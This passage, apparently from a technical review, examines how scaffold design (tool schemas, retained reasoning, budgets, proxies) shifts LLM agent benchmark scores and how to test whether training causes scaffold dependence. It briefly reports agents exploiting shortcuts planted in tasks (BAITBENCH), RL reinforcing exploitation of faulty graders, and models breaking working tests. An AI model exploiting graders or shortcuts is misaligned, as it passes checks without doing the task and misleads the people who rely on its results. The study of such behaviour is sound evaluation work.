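A scaffold's tool schema is its full set of tool definitions, and designers can package the same operations in many ways. A coding scaffold that offers `open`, `search_file`, `edit` and `submit` could instead offer one tool called `workspace`, with an argument that selects the operation. It could also require the agent to open a transaction, supply each argument in a separate call and then commit.

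Liu, Tan and colleagues (a different team from Liu and Han) tested such alternatives systematically in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026). Their synthetic environment has 168 operations and 2,748 tasks. They rewrote its schema in 31 ways and built a translator that converts each call back into the original operation. Before testing any model, they checked that the correct solution to each task still produced the same actions and the same final state. They then tested nine open-weight models under all the schemas and two closed models under 13 of them.

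The results for Qwen3-4B, before any training by the researchers, show which changes mattered.

| Tool schema | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 77% |
| Tool descriptions removed | 78% |
| Arguments in a different order | 78% |
| Class name added to each tool name | 70% |
| All the tools of a domain merged into one | 36% |
| Each action spread over open, write and commit calls | 28% |
| Argument names available only on request | 7% |

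Changing a single tool's appearance had little effect on most of the open models. Splitting tools into more specialised ones was also mostly harmless, but merging a domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. With merged tools, the two Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points when the arguments formed a flat list, but solved only 20% to 25% of the tasks when the arguments were nested.

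Meaningless tool names hurt the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, had some of their worst results when class names were added to the tool names, and each model's scores varied by 32 points across schemas. Designers therefore can't assume that a change that doesn't affect one model will be safe for another.

On four existing tool-use benchmarks, Liu and colleagues again found that merging tools lowered scores. On three of them, schemas that merged tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 26 to 67 points, while changes to a single tool's appearance lowered it by at most 10. The agents could not correct a rejected call, so the losses may be larger than they would be in a scaffold that allowed corrections.

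Merging tools changes only the form of the interface, because the agent has the same operations and information. This is less clear for schemas that split one action into several calls. They lead to the same final states, but the agent needs more turns and has to carry an identifier from one call to the next. Under a turn limit, that leaves fewer turns for the rest of the task. The newest open models coped with these longer procedures, while most of the earlier ones failed badly. One such procedure, in which the agent first exchanges a value for an identifier, did not lower the scores of models that managed the extra call, and some scored higher than they had with the original schema.

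### When the parser rejects a good action

If an agent chooses the right operation but calls it by the wrong name, the parser rejects the call, and the file or database doesn't change. Trying again uses a turn. If the agent repeats the rejected call until the run ends, it gets nothing done, and the benchmark gives it a zero, the same score as an agent that never understood the task.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from such rejections by rerunning the tests with a scaffold that executed badly formed calls whenever the translator could identify the intended operation. Any additional successes came from agents that had chosen correctly but written the call in the wrong form. Success increased by far the most with fully merged tools, where the Qwen3 and smaller Qwen2.5 models kept calling the original tools by name. For Llama-3.1-8B, rejected calls explained almost all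 the loss in one of the schemas with split tools. The Qwen3.5 models gained almost nothing from the lenient scaffold, so their losses with nested arguments must have another cause, such as wrong values.

Two simple remedies support this explanation for Qwen3-4B. Adding a sentence to the prompt that described how to call the merged tool raised success by 28 points. Constrained decoding, in which software prevents the model from writing tokens that would make its output invalid, raised it by 29 points when applied only to the first call. Each remedy recovered about 70% of the loss caused by the merge without changing the model's weights, so the model could evidently already do many of these tasks.

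The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how large a formatting loss can be in coding. They connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, to their benchmark in two ways and used the same model, GLM 5.1, in both. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch in the "unified diff" format. With the full adapter, it edited the files through its tools, and the benchmark software extracted the patch from the repository. The full adapter raised the share of solved tasks from 19.3% to 71.2%, averaged over three runs. (This is the experiment that Liu and Han cite with slightly different figures.)

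A unified diff is easy to get wrong. To correct line 42 of `client.py`, the model would have to write a header such as `@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@`, which gives the starting line and the number of lines in the passage before and after the change. It would then have to copy the neighbouring lines exactly and mark the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign. A miscounted line or a missing line break at the end can make the patch unusable, even if the repair itself is correct.

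With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of patches failed to apply to the repository, compared with fewer than 1.5% with the full adapter. Of the minimal adapter's patches that did apply, about 62% succeeded (19.3 / 30.9). If the rejected patches had succeeded at the same rate, formatting would explain roughly 43 of the 52 percentage points between the adapters. It probably explains somewhat less, because easy issues tend to need short patches, which are easier to format. The full adapter may also have helped agents test a change before submitting it, which would be a difference in what they could do rather than in formatting.

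Format errors can also distort estimates of what training achieves. In one of the crop simulators that Gui and colleagues used, the untrained model got the output format wrong at every decision when told to reason first, so it scored the same as doing nothing. Some of the improvement after RL came from learning the format. That part of the gain may disappear in a scaffold that expects another format, even if the farming decisions carry over perfectly.

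### History and retained reasoning

Many current models write private reasoning before each visible reply or tool call. The scaffold determines whether that reasoning stays in the prompt on later turns. If the scaffold removes it, the model can see what it did earlier but not why, and has to work out its plan again. A model that was always trained with its earlier reasoning in the prompt also faces an unfamiliar kind of prompt. It may never have learned to write its important conclusions in the visible text, because it didn't need to during training.

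The best-known example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. The score compares the agent's action count with that of humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low scores of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

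OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. It gives no separate result for each setting, so it is unknown how much keeping the reasoning contributed on its own.

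ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on its semi-private set. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

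| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each scaffold and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the gap between scaffolds is 36 points. Press reports also compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%.

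Retained reasoning probably does not explain the whole gap. In the bottom row of the table, the score rose by 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting really switches private reasoning off, there was little to retain, so most of the gain must come from compaction or some other difference in how the history is handled. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps it put more of its reasoning into the visible notes when it could not reason privately, though ARC Prize did not test this.

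OpenAI trains its models with earlier reasoning retained, and these results are what we would expect if the models had overfit to scaffolds that keep it. But removing the reasoning also removes information, so an agent with no such training might do just as badly without it. There are no scores from before training, so we can't tell whether training widened the gap. OpenAI also doesn't say in its post how much of this training is SFT and how much is RL.

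Lost information may not fully explain the poor performance. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness supplies everything an agent needs to solve each game and lets the model keep notes, so a model that wrote excellent notes might lose very little. To test whether training causes the poor performance, one could train two copies of a model, one with access to its earlier reasoning and one without, and run each in both scaffolds. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports such an experiment.

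### Budgets and stopping rules

An agent's token budget can determine whether it succeeds even when the prompt stays the same, because a run ends at the limit even if the agent is close to a solution. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in one simple scaffold with very large budgets. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best result, which let them calculate what the score would have been under any smaller budget.

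The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the level published evaluations typically use to the level used in the study. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the highest one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
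| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks are partly due to generous starting budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts with a lower budget and reports an increase of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when it rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, extra tokens barely helped even from a very low starting budget.

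Stopping rules have a separate effect. In many evaluations the first submitted answer ends the run, but McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 times. The gain in success over the first submission alone ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. In half of the runs, agents also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

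The feedback gives the agent information it would rarely have in ordinary use. Even the gains without feedback are somewhat overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user who receives several different answers still has to pick the right one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

A fixed token budget also affects some models more than others. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models can solve more of those tasks, so they lose more. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the leading models given 2.5 million tokens had an estimated 80% chance of completing work that takes a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing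 work that takes about 14 hours.

A scaffold's turn limit can confuse a test for overfitting, because training may change how many turns an agent takes. RL can teach a model to check its repairs more thoroughly or, with a penalty for long trajectories like the one Golubev and colleagues used, to finish sooner. An agent that takes twice as many turns after training might do worse than the untrained model in a new scaffold with a low turn limit, even though it had become better at the task. Raising the limit, or at least counting the runs that reached it, would show whether this had happened.

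## How can one test whether training made an agent depend on its scaffold?

Showing what training added takes at least four scores. The model before training and the model after it should each be scored in the training scaffold and in a scaffold absent from training. Comparing only finished models in different scaffolds can't show what training added. Both models should attempt the same tasks under the same limits, and none of the tasks should come from the training data. Suppose the four scores are as follows (the numbers are invented).

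| | Training scaffold | New scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| After training | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Gain in points | 20 | 12 | |

The trained model scores 18 points lower in the new scaffold, but training widened the gap by only 8. Another way to express the result is the retained gain, the share of the improvement that survives the move:

retained gain = (trained − base in the new scaffold) / (trained − base in the training scaffold)

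Here the retained gain is 12/20, or 60%. A value of 100% means that the whole gain carried over, and a negative value means that training made the model worse in the new scaffold. In the figures from Thangarajah and colleagues in the opening section, SFT on OpenHands trajectories has a retained gain of about 125% in mini-swe-agent and −42% in OpenCode.

The "before" model has to be the one that the training under study started from. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful trajectories from four coding scaffolds, then applied RL to the fine-tuned model with recorded trajectories from the same four. They tested the original, fine-tuned and RL-trained models in all four scaffolds and in a fifth, minimal one kept out of training. Comparing the RL-trained model with the fine-tuned one isolates the effect of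 RL, whereas comparing it with the original measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and RL.

A result can be hard to interpret if the base model was not tested in every scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model in a newer release of Claude Code, where it scored 1.8 points higher than in the release used for training. They report no base-model score for the newer release, so the model may have scored higher only because that release is easier to work in.

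Even with all four scores, a low retained gain may only mean that the new scaffold leaves less room for improvement, wherever the model trains. To check, researchers can train a second copy of the base model in the new scaffold, with the same tasks and amount of training. If that copy gains 13 points, the first copy's 12 points are nearly all that was available. If it gains 25, the first copy is missing about half. Le and colleagues didn't train any model in only one scaffold, so their study can't show whether training in four scaffolds helped the gains carry over.

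### Points and ratios can disagree

In another invented case, training raises a model's score from 40% to 60% in the training scaffold and from 10% to 20% in a new one.

| Measure of improvement | Training scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20 | 10 |
| Score after training ÷ score before | 1.5 | 2 |
| Odds after training ÷ odds before | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In percentage points, the model gained only half as much in the new scaffold as in the training scaffold, and the gap between the two widened from 30 to 40 points. As a ratio of the score after training to the score before, the model improved more in the new scaffold. The odds, meaning solved tasks divided by unsolved ones, rose by the same factor in both.

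Real results can show the same conflict. In Thangarajah and colleagues' comparison of four scaffolds, SFT widened the range of SERA-32B's scores from 21 to 28 points but raised its worst score from 28% to 49% of its best.

Points are usually the most useful measure because they show how many more tasks the model solves for a user. But a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction, so a difference in points can be misleading. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing a new scaffold in which the base model scores about as well as in the training scaffold. If the two base scores are equal, all three measures agree on which scaffold the model improved more in. Otherwise, researchers should publish all four scores and choose their main measure before seeing the results.

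Retained gain also becomes erratic when the gain in the training scaffold is small, so it is informative only when training has clearly helped there. In one of Le and colleagues' versions of RL, the average gain over the fine-tuned model was 0.77 points in the four training scaffolds. In the held-out scaffold, the estimated gain was 0.72 points with four attempts per task and 0.13 points with eight. The retained gain is therefore 94% or 17%, depending on which estimate is used. The two estimates use slightly different sets of tasks, and neither gain in the held-out scaffold is statistically distinguishable from zero.

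### From a paraphrase to a different scaffold

Researchers can narrow down which scaffold feature a model depends on by starting with small changes to the scaffold and working up to larger ones. At each step, they can measure how much more the trained model's performance drops than the base model's. A drop in a completely different scaffold doesn't identify the feature responsible.

| Change | Likely meaning of an additional loss after training |
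|---|---|
| Paraphrased instructions | The model depends on particular wording |
| Reordered prompt sections | It depends on where information appears |
| Renamed tools | It has learned to call tools by name without relying on their descriptions |
| New action syntax | It still writes actions in the form rewarded or copied in training |
| New history policy | Its way of working relies on certain information staying in the prompt |
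| Different scaffold | It depends on something in the training scaffold, but the cause is unknown |

The first four changes can leave the agent's information and abilities intact if the researchers make them carefully. Renaming a tool means changing its name everywhere in the prompt, or the instructions would refer to a tool that no longer exists. A new history policy, however, may remove information, so an equal drop in performance in the base and trained models is not evidence of overfitting.

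Aissi and colleagues focused on the smallest prompt changes when they tested models after RL. They trained some models on all four of their prompt formulations, so they wrote a fifth to have an unseen one for the test. It renames and reorders the prompt's sections and adds a tag.

Replacing the whole scaffold changes the tools, the feedback and the rules of interaction at once. A model that copes with every smaller change but fails this test may depend on a combination of features, or on a feature that the smaller changes didn't cover, such as a planning phase. The order of the steps is only a rule of thumb, because even a new release of the training scaffold can change several features. The newer Claude Code in Thangarajah and colleagues' test had different tool schemas and managed turns differently.

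### Format failures and decision failures

An agent that chooses the right action but writes it in the wrong form needs a different remedy from one that chooses badly. The simplest check is to count the actions that the parser rejects and the runs that contain no valid action. Researchers can then estimate how much these failures lowered the success rate by assuming, as in the OpenClaw experiment, that the rejected attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest.

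A more direct test uses an adapter to convert actions from the old syntax into the new one, much as the lenient scaffold did in the tool-schema tests. The adapter must not correct the agent's choices, so if the model tries to edit the wrong line, the adapter must pass that mistake on. Suppose a trained model solves 50% of tasks in its training scaffold and 20% in a new one. If the adapter raises the second score to 45%, formatting accounted for 25 of the 30 missing points. The base model needs the same adapter, since some of its actions may also be in the wrong form.

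Researchers can also put a few correctly written actions in the prompt. These examples should come from unrelated tasks, so that they show the syntax without revealing a solution.

If examples aren't enough, brief retraining in the new scaffold can show how quickly the model recovers. Suppose 20 trajectories bring the trained model back to almost 50%, while the same 20 bring the base model only to 30%. Then the trained model probably already had the skill and only needed to learn the new form. Without the base model for comparison, one couldn't rule out that the retraining taught the skill. Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because an old habit may be hard to unlearn even if the model's decisions are sound.

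The runs can provide further clues. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested finished models on 58 chains of coding requests, in mini-swe-agent and three other scaffolds. When a model failed a chain both in mini-swe-agent and in another scaffold, it first failed at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that it should have left working in 26% of chains in mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% elsewhere. Rejected actions can't directly explain the higher rates, because an agent has to make a valid change to break a working test.

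Some zero scores come from scaffold errors rather than from the agent's formatting or decisions. When Le and colleagues ran a second model, Seed-Coder-8B, in OpenHands and Qwen Code, all 1,000 attempts in each scaffold ended in a scaffold error. They classed these results as unmeasurable. An error that ends only some attempts is easier to miss, because the score can still be above zero. The same error ended 287 of 999 attempts by the original Qwen3-8B in Qwen Code, where the model scored 7.4%.

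Researchers need to decide how to treat failed runs before they see the scores. Liu and Han count a run that reaches a time, turn or token limit as an ordinary attempt and exclude only runs lost to infrastructure faults. Le and colleagues also exclude infrastructure failures, and they analyse a combination of model and scaffold only if at least 95% of its attempts received a valid grade.

### How many tasks are enough?

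A score based on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate. This is the typical size of the error from using a limited sample. At a pass rate of 50% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. When researchers compare independent scores, the variances add, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2 for a difference between two scores and doubles for a difference between two differences.

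| Quantity | Standard error, 500 tasks | Standard error, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Difference between two scores | 3.2 points | 10.0 points |
| Difference between two differences | 4.5 points | 14.1 points |

Testing for overfitting means checking whether the gap between scaffolds changed during training, so it needs the bottom row. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which is 9 points with 500 tasks and 28 points with 50. In the first invented example, training widened the gap by 8 points. Even with 500 tasks, that result would have borderline statistical significance, and the interval for the share of the gain retained, 60%, would run from roughly 30% to 90%.

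Pairing outcomes by task, instead of treating the scores as independent, can reduce the error considerably. A task that an agent solves in both scaffolds, or in neither, adds nothing to the difference. If a share d of the n tasks changes outcome between scaffolds and the overall difference is small, the earlier √k rule gives a standard error of about √(d/n). In Liu and Han's test on hard tasks, 13% of outcomes changed between scaffolds. At that rate, the error for 500 tasks falls from 3.2 to 1.6 points. If the changes in the base model's outcomes are unrelated to those in the trained model's, the error for the difference between differences falls from 4.5 to 2.3 points. With 50 tasks, that second error is still 7.2 points, too large to detect anything but severe overfitting.

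These approximations are poor when few outcomes differ, so Liu and Han used McNemar's exact test. It calculates how likely a split at least as one-sided as the observed one would be if each differing outcome were equally likely to favour either scaffold. If five tasks differ and all favour the same scaffold, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so a significant result requires at least six differing tasks.

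On their 45 hard tasks, two runs give different results on only about six, and no difference between two scaffolds, however large, had an 80% chance of being detected. On 447 tasks, a difference of 5.2 points had that chance. A change in the gap between scaffolds has about twice the variance, so it would need to be roughly 7.4 points to be detected as reliably.

Smaller samples can still give rough estimates. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared scaffolds on 15 tasks and found that the same model's score differed by up to 27 points, or four tasks, between scaffolds. Single runs varied randomly by about 13 points, so the paper presents the scores as estimates and doesn't test them for significance.

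Running each task several times reduces the error from randomness between runs, but not the error from testing on a limited set of tasks. When Le and colleagues went from four attempts per task to eight, the smallest difference they could reliably detect fell from 1.2–1.4 points to 0.9–1.1. They could detect such small differences partly because their models solved only 4% to 5% of the tasks in the held-out scaffold, and scores vary less at such low rates. Detecting equally small differences in an agent that solves half its tasks would require a larger test.

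Repeated attempts at one task are not independent tasks. Le and colleagues accounted for this with a bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the tasks, kept all the attempts at each selected task together, and recalculated the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* applies the same idea to whole repositories, because an agent that struggles with one task in a repository may struggle with the others.

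Training is also partly random, so testing one trained agent on more tasks can't show whether a second training run would produce the same dependence on the scaffold. Le and colleagues ran two versions of RL three times each, changing only the random seed. In the held-out scaffold, one version led by 0.62 points on the first seed but trailed by 0.20 on the third.

### Running any model in an unmodified scaffold

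Many scaffolds are built for one company's models. Rewriting the code to accept another model could change the scaffold under test. An interception layer between the scaffold and the model avoids the need for rewriting.

*Polar* (2026), a system for RL in existing scaffolds, shows how such a layer works. The researchers change a setting so that the scaffold sends its requests to a proxy, a program that relays messages, instead of the usual provider. The proxy identifies the provider's format from the request and converts the messages, tool definitions and settings into the format that the substitute model's server accepts. It then converts the model's reply back. If the scaffold needs the text in pieces, the proxy first collects the whole reply and then imitates a stream. The scaffold still writes the prompts, runs the tools and controls when to stop.

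A proxy can also measure every scaffold in the same way. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) uses one to count tokens, so the total includes tokens spent on work that a scaffold delegates to another agent. Two of its setups bypassed the proxy because their subscription login worked only with Anthropic's service, so the study relied on the usage figures those setups reported.

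A proxy that translates between a scaffold and a substitute model can introduce faults that look like poor performance. Thangarajah and colleagues tried to connect a substitute model to OpenAI's Codex CLI. Their proxy reported success on every call, but Codex CLI stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a repair, so they dropped it from the study. Claude Code may also send simple jobs, such as finding files, to a lighter model than the one under test, so the researchers ran some tests with a setting that forced it to use one model throughout.

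Subtler changes can occur inside the messages. For HY4-Preview, Liu and Han's proxy merged system messages that Claude Code sent during a conversation into the preceding user message. The model received the same words in the same order, but under the user role instead of the system role.

If a fault affects the base and trained models equally, comparing their gains removes much of its effect, but this doesn't work when the fault depends on training. Two of the fine-tuned models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested had a limit of 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code and made requests fail. The researchers extended the models' limits. Otherwise, the failures would have looked like overfitting to the training scaffold.

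The best way to check whether a translation proxy affects scores is to run a model that the scaffold supports directly, both with and without the proxy. If the proxy has no effect, the two scores should differ no more than two ordinary runs do. Liu and Han checked this less directly. Claude Code needed a proxy for other companies' models but not for Claude Opus 5.5, so if the proxy had been lowering its scores, Claude Code should have done better than the other scaffolds with Opus. It had no lead on the hard tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on the larger set was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

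Scaffolds can also interfere with grading when no proxy is involved. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the Pi and OpenCode scaffolds gave agents a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node, and the grader then crashed.

### One scaffold, each developer's own, or a full grid?

Testing every model in one fixed scaffold shows which model does best there. Zhang and colleagues accept this comparison as valid, but only for the chosen scaffold. That scaffold may favour a model trained in it, and outsiders often don't know which scaffolds a developer used in training.

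Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold is better for someone choosing a finished product, because it tests the combination that customers will run, but it can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, uses this design. It also reran two of the models in OpenCode to check whether the scaffolds explained the differences between models. The rate of exploiting shortcuts rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The intervals for both changes included zero, so the check found no clear effect of the scaffold but couldn't rule one out.

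Testing every model in every scaffold shows whether the ranking of models depends on the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues recommend evaluating an underlying model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. When the aim is to evaluate a deployed system, they treat its scaffold as part of the system being tested.

A grid can show that training caused a dependence only if it also includes each model's starting version, which outsiders often can't obtain for commercial models. The number of runs also grows quickly. Le and colleagues tested six model versions in four scaffolds, with two attempts at each of 500 tasks, which took 24,000 runs. Testing one trained model and its base in three scaffolds, with the same tasks and number of attempts, would take 6,000.

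## Why might reinforcement learning pick up surface form instead of skill?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to rely on surface form because the reward depends on the outcome of a run, not on how the model chose its actions. If a feature of the prompt predicts the right action as well as the real structure of the task does, a model that follows the feature gets as much reward as one that has learned the task.

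The basic update rule of RL shows why. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the standard policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, J(θ) for its expected reward, τ for a trajectory and R(τ) for that trajectory's reward. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of action aₜ, given what the model has seen so far. The formula adds up these changes over a trajectory, multiplies the sum by the trajectory's reward and averages the result over many trajectories. Practical algorithms, such as the group-based one that Golubev and colleagues used, rescale the reward but keep this structure.

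No term in the formula represents the reason for an action. A rewarded action strengthens every weight that contributed to it, whether that weight responded to a tool's description or to the tool's place in a list. (For the same reason, RL can strengthen behaviour that merely exploits a faulty grader.)

### A tool list that gives away the answer

Suppose an agent must choose between two tools, only one of which suits the task. It earns 1 for the right tool and 0 for the wrong one. During training, the scaffold happens to list the right tool first every time. In this hypothetical model, the weight w_d controls how strongly the agent follows the tools' descriptions, and w_p controls how strongly it favours the first position. It picks the right tool with probability

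q = σ(d·w_d + w_p), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The number d measures how clearly the model can tell from the descriptions which tool fits. The policy gradient for the two weights is then

∂J/∂w_d = d·q(1 − q) and ∂J/∂w_p = q(1 − q).

With d = 1, the two gradients are identical. If both weights start at zero, the agent chooses correctly half the time at first, and the weights stay equal as they grow. When each reaches 2, the agent is right 98% of the time. If the list is then shuffled, the agent still succeeds 98% of the time when the right tool comes first. When the right tool comes second, the preference for the first position cancels the effect of the description, and success falls to σ(2 − 2), or 50%.

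A tool's position is often easier to use than its description. With d = 0.5, w_d grows only half as fast as w_p. The agent again reaches 98% in training, with w_d at 1.6 and w_p at 3.2, but it now picks the right tool only 8% of the time when that tool is listed second. By contrast, a model that already chooses well by description before RL (w_d = 3, w_p = 0 and d = 1) reaches 98% after each weight has risen by only 0.5.

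| Model before RL | Training list | Right tool second | Shuffled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, descriptions as easy to use as position | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| No skill, descriptions half as easy to use | 98% | 8% | 53% |
| Already chooses by description | 98% | 95% | 97% |

All three agents have the same training score, so the score can't be used to tell which of them relies on position. In the top and bottom rows, half of the gain from training remains after the shuffle, but the skilled model had gained only 3 points. The harm a shortcut does therefore depends heavily on what the model could do before RL.

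A shortcut that works also slows further learning. As q rises from 50% to 98%, the factor q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, which leaves only a weak signal for learning the descriptions. In group-based RL, a group of ten successes gives no learning signal, because every reward equals the group's average.

Shuffling the list during training removes the correlation between the two cues, so position predicts nothing and training consistently increases only w_d. Even a few exceptions help. If the right tool comes first in 90% of the training tasks, w_p still grows at the start, but the other 10% eventually stop its growth, while w_d can keep rising.

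SFT on examples of the right choice would also strengthen the two weights in the ratio d to 1, so in this example it would produce the same dependence on position as RL. If RL is less prone to shortcuts than SFT, the reason must be something this example leaves out.

### Irrelevant observations that track progress

Researchers described this problem in RL before anyone trained LLM agents with it. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) examined agents that learned to play Sonic the Hedgehog from images. The agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving horizontally through them. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the agents' choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard, along with clouds and other background objects. These change as an agent advances through a level, so it can use them to choose its next move in a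 level it has already practised.

Two further tests supported this reading. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was about 40, so the improvements are modest but probably real.

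Song and colleagues describe what the agent observes in state s as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f produces the features that matter in every level, such as obstacles. The function g_θ, where θ identifies the level and not the model's weights, produces features that differ between levels and don't help in general, such as background textures. The function h combines the two into one observation. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent does worse because g_θ has changed, although the task has not. Aissi and colleagues' definition of prompt overfitting applies much the same idea to text, with prompt formulations in place of images.

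In a simple linear version of the problem, the irrelevant part of the observation contains all the information in the state, but encodes it differently in each level. With only one training level, a policy can take any share α of its action from the useful part and 1 − α from the irrelevant part. Every value of α earns the same reward in training, but only α = 1 works in all levels. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step case that gradient descent from a random start can't remove the irrelevant share.

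In their linear experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. Wider networks and additional layers reduced the gap. That gives some hope for large models, but these networks were tiny by comparison and began with no knowledge, whereas an LLM has usually seen many ways of writing an instruction before RL starts.

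Much of a scaffold also never changes, unlike Sonic's timer. If the `edit` tool has the same name in every training run, the name can't correlate with progress. But the model may learn to ignore the part of the prompt that defines its tools, because reading it has never made a difference.

### The case for RL

RL might still generalise better than SFT because it trains a model on its own outputs. SFT raises the probability of every token in a recorded example, including wording the model would almost never produce. RL can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally. It may therefore reach a high reward with smaller changes to the model and do less damage to other abilities, such as following unfamiliar instructions.

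Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, cite two studies that support the premise. Huan and colleagues found that training on mathematics changed models' output probabilities less with RL than with SFT. The RL models also improved on other kinds of task, whereas the SFT models often got worse on tasks that need no reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL.

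The best-known direct comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test, as specified in the prompt. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through real streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as left or right turns at test.

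The researchers took a model that had already been through some SFT and trained it further with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute for each. The table gives results under the changed rules, measured as the share of games solved for the card game and the share of single steps correct for navigation.

| Task | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
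| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The navigation result is the most relevant to scaffolds, because the model has to express similar movements in a new vocabulary. RL also carried over better to changes in the images. After training on black suits, the RL model's score on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%.

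The card results are less impressive than the title suggests. After a gain of 3.5 points, the RL model still failed 85% of the games in text. The gain also depended on the training setup, in which a checking program commented on each answer and let the model try again. RL raised the score under the new rule by about 6 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with a single round.

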